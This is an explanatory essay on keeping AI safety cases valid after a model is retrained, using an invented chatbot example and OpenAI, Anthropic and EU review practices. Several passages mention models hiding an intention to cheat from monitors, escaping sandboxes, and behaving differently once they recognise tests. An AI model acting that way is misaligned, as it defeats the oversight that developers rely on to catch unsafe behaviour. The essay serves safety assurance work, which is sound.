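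Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model, with additional safeguards on Fable 5.1 for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Their safety cases could share evidence about what the model can do without safeguards, but each would need its own evidence about how its safeguards perform.

### A retrained model

Finally, the company fine-tunes the model on customer conversations to make its answers shorter and friendlier. Step 1 is easy because the company made the change itself and knows the date. The engineers put a cross on C1, the model version. G1 introduces C1 and everything below G1 inherits it, so the rules flag all twelve goals, strategies and solutions.

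The engineers can clear only the access audit and G6, the goal it supports. The audit examined accounts, servers and connections, and the company installs the new version on the same servers behind the same filter. The filter tests are in doubt, although the filter is unchanged, because they measured how well it caught harmful answers from version 1.0, and shorter answers may give it less text to recognise.

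| Change | Element with the cross | Flagged | Cleared | Left in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the scorer | Capability tests (Sn1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Replaced output filter | Filter version (C2) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Retrained model | Model version (C1) | 12 | 2 | 10 |

In the fine-tuning experiments of 2025 and 2026, the subject of the training data was often a poor guide to what changed. That is a reason to hesitate before writing "no impact" beside G2, even though friendlier answers may seem unrelated to hacking. To justify the note, the team would have to test version 1.1, which would mean replacing the old evidence, and that is more work than clearing it.

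Drawing the argument differently would not help much. If the author had attached the model version to G2, G4 and G5 separately, the rules would have flagged ten elements and left out only the two that the engineers cleared. But the author would have had to decide, before knowing what the change would be, that no future model could affect the audit.

At step 4, the company can go back to version 1.0, a repair that the reactor team did not have. All the old evidence then applies again because the testers measured exactly those weights. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in this way in April 2025. The company could also narrow the safety case's context by limiting version 1.1 to a few vetted customers while it runs the tests.

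Suppose the company tests version 1.1 and finds that the model now answers 5% of harmful requests. If the developers correct this with more training, they create version 1.2, and the rules flag all twelve elements again, as they would after any change to the weights. Changing the filter instead would put only five elements in doubt, so the company has some reason to fix the problem there. It would then have to weaken G4, because the model would still answer too many harmful requests, and require more of the filter in G5.

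If version 1.1 passes, step 5 is short. The engineers update C1 to version 1.1, replace four solutions, and keep the access audit and the wording of the seven goals and strategies.

### Why margins and diverse evidence help less

The model refused all 300 harmful requests. If it answers such a request with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that version 1.0 answers fewer than about 1% of such requests. G4 allows 2%, about twice that bound.

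The bound depends on the requests being independent and similar to what real users would send. If the testers wrote ten requests and reworded each one 30 times, they learned much less than they would have from 300 independent requests.

The bound also applies only to version 1.0. The 300 old results would be the same whether version 1.1's failure rate was 0.1% or 30%. The twofold margin is enough only if retraining at most doubled the failure rate, which the engineers can find out only by testing version 1.1. The margin in the capability tests has the same problem. In the scorer example, the margin between 8 and 15 covered an error in measuring one model, but retraining produces a different model.

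However, testers can collect evidence that covers more than one set of weights. Goemans and colleagues point out that outsiders may get more out of a model than the company's testers did, for example by fine-tuning it. They want testers to try the same methods where the attackers in question could use them, and recommend conservative limits in case the testers miss something. Suppose the testers in the example had fine-tuned version 1.0 on hacking exercises and it still solved only 11 of 40. Training on friendly conversations would then be unlikely to raise its score past 15, which would be a fairly good reason to keep some of the capability evidence after light retraining.

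Failing to bring out an ability through fine-tuning would still not prove that the model lacks it. Goemans and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can fail if the training examples are poor, and that a government might have better examples than the testers. Refusals are weaker evidence of safety, because further training can usually remove them.

Diverse evidence can still depend on a single model version. The five solutions looked diverse when the scorer was faulty because most of them did not depend on it, but the capability tests, red-teaming, refusal tests and filter tests all measured version 1.0. One round of retraining therefore puts both routes in S1 in doubt at the same time, even though either is sufficient alone.

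Engineers can add evidence that depends less on the weights, such as proof that they can withdraw the service within minutes. Some safeguards that look separate from the model still depend on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. One layer is monitoring, which OpenAI says depends on how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out, so retraining could make a model harder to monitor even if the monitor stays the same.

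The same can be true of an access audit. OpenAI tests its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which its models train, by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape. A sandbox that contained last month's model may not contain a more capable one. The engineers in the example could clear the audit because it covered how customers reach a chatbot. If the model could run commands on the company's own computers, they would have to check it too.

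### What makes OpenAI look again

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI expects that making such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability.

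The weights change throughout a training run, so a safety case written at the start would soon describe an old model. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Containment depends least on any one version of the model, so the evidence for it should stay valid longer than test results, provided engineers keep testing the containment against stronger models.

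Several of the guidelines resemble steps in the 1999 process:

- **Challenge.** If someone finds a new problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company has to start its plan for pausing all related runs. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- **Tracing.** IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that engineers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, for example to generate data or grade other models. This is like the two fault trees that shared one failure rate, because the damage follows a route that a diagram of one model's argument might not show.
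- **Review.** A colleague who did not write the case writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond. Research leadership, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto.

The dissenting report directly addresses the worry about confirmation bias, and does so more strongly than asking the authors to list their own doubts would. However, the colleague works for the same company.

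The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI said that it reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. How well these reviews catch an update like version 1.1 depends on whether OpenAI repeats them for every update.

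OpenAI also uses evidence from one model to make decisions about another. In August 2026, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs and evaluations to study how the models behaved and to check its safeguards. This is sensible because finding problems in a small run takes fewer resources. However, this approach only works for behaviour that appears at the smaller scale, and OpenAI expects new complexity at each new level of capability.

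The company has asked others to adopt a trigger too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, under which companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations.

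*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, states that every company policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds. These thresholds work for changes that make a model more capable, but retraining can change what a model is inclined to do without making it more capable. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would probably not have crossed a perplexity threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a threshold based on it alone could also miss some gains in capability.

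### What Anthropic carries over

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers all its models, and a system card for each new model that explains whether the model changes the latest report. In terms of the 1999 process, the Risk Report is the standing argument and the system card records the impact of one change.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, shows how much work the company repeats for a new model. Anthropic tested the model's refusals, its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages, its honesty and its general behaviour. For chemical and biological weapons, it ran only automated tests. It left out expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help, because it judged that Opus 5 does not go beyond an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

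The automated tests did not clearly support this. On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.47 for Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. Across the automated tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better.

Anthropic gave more weight to a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that attach to one target protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, partly because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

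The conclusion may well be right, since the experiment was closer to real research than a question set. But it rests on three runs, and one of the two models was not the final version. Developers would also want to stop a model from getting stuck in self-checking, and later retraining might do so. If Anthropic drew this reasoning in GSN, "Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 in biology" would need its own goal, with the experiment as a solution and the model version as context. An engineer could then see that the next update challenges that goal.

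Anthropic relies on a second kind of reuse that seems sturdier. It finds it hard to say whether a model could significantly help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it treats Opus 5 as if it could. It applies the same protections as for Opus 4.8, including real-time filters, limits on who can get exemptions, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic adds that a model's exact capability matters less when the protections are already in place. This argument does not rely on the model being weak, so a more capable update does not by itself invalidate it. The company still has to show that the protections work on the new model's answers.

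Comparing a new model with a more capable one is not enough for every claim. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic nevertheless rated its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. A company that had compared only capabilities would have carried over the old, lower rating. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also compared the new model with the company's most capable one and assessed alignment separately.

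### What triggers a review under European rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic lists it among the regimes its compliance framework covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the company's released models, and in some cases models it uses internally, that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

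According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to check at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

In the invented example, an integration might let the chatbot run commands on a customer's computer. The weights would stay the same, but G1 would no longer describe how people use the model, so the engineers would mark a change of context. The six-monthly check helps engineers notice slow changes that nobody reports, such as attackers gradually learning better prompts. It is much more frequent than the three-yearly review in the British railway regulations of 1994, although language models change much faster than trains.

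Under the rule about further training, the company decides whether capabilities have changed, which requires testing the retrained model. A capability test could miss that a model had become friendlier and less likely to refuse, because its capabilities would be roughly the same as before. If Blockport's summary is accurate, the six-monthly check might be the first formal occasion to notice such a change.

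### The case for re-evaluating everything

A company could treat each retrained model as new. In the example, the team would then repeat all five solutions, including the access audit, and recheck the attack descriptions, the limits and the two routes.

The main reason for full re-evaluation is that nobody can yet predict reliably what retraining will change. It also catches problems in the safety argument's structure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, so repeating those tests would not have found the failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole action sequences before restoring limited access.

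Outside evaluators could make full re-evaluation more credible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI would give four organisations access to its systems, including training data and saved versions of models. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs after training.

Goemans and colleagues describe experiments with human participants as expensive and difficult to design well, and a company that updates a model every month could not run a new set each time. Requiring them for every update would encourage companies to update less often, which would also delay safety fixes. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer requirements slow down releases and considers this worthwhile. The trade-off might be different for a small developer with one chatbot.

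### The case for reusing some of the old evidence

In selective reuse, engineers repeat only the work that the retraining puts in doubt, which is the idea behind transfer assurance. In the example, they would certainly keep the access audit, and perhaps the expert red-teaming if the automated capability score barely changed.

Anthropic's omission of uplift trials for Opus 5 is an example of this. Anthropic reasoned that such trials would be unlikely to change the assessment of a model that does not push the frontier. If so, skipping them frees experts to spend longer on a model that does. The most expensive tests are also usually the hardest to repeat consistently, so new results might differ from the old ones by chance.

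The inference from the old evidence to the new model is only as strong as the claim linking the two models, such as "version 1.1 is no better at hacking than version 1.0". In the example, an unchanged capability score would give that claim some support, but the scorer bug shows that such a score can be wrong. If the engineers relied on the score, they would be using a single test to justify keeping the red-teaming, and the two solutions under G2 would no longer be diverse.

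Reusing old evidence is easiest to defend when that evidence gives an upper limit. For example, testers who fine-tuned version 1.0 to bring out its hacking ability have shown roughly how far light training can raise that ability. Reuse is hardest to defend for refusals, honesty and other behaviour that a small amount of training can change in either direction.

### The case for keeping the structure and renewing the evidence

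A middle course is to keep the goals, strategies, test sets and limits, and repeat the tests. In the example, the engineers would change the model version, replace four solutions, and keep the rest unless a result was bad. They would not have to decide again what an apprentice can do, how to choose 300 requests or whether each of the two routes is sufficient alone. As with the retrained vision systems, repeating the automated tests would take little work compared with designing them.

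Using the same tests for each update also makes versions easy to compare. If version 1.0 solved 11 exercises and version 1.1 solved 13, the team could see that the margin was shrinking before the model reached the limit.

The structure of the argument can also become wrong. Suppose version 1.1 solves 22 exercises, more than the average apprentice. The inability route has then failed, and new evidence of the same kind cannot repair it. Strategy S1 has only one route left, so the safeguards alone have to support the top goal. The engineers would need to ask whether a filter that seemed adequate as one of two protections is good enough as the only one. The safeguards goal might also need new sub-goals, for example about how quickly the company can respond when someone gets past the filter. Anthropic similarly decided to assume that its models can help with known biological weapons and to argue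 from protections.

The tests can become outdated too, even if the questions stay the same. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting levels of recognition at which a run must stop. If version 1.0 could not recognise the 300 refusal tests and version 1.1 can, the same 300 refusals are weaker evidence for version 1.1, because it may behave differently with real users. An engineer who kept the structure would have to add an assumption beside G4 that the model behaves the same when it recognises a test, and check it after each retraining.
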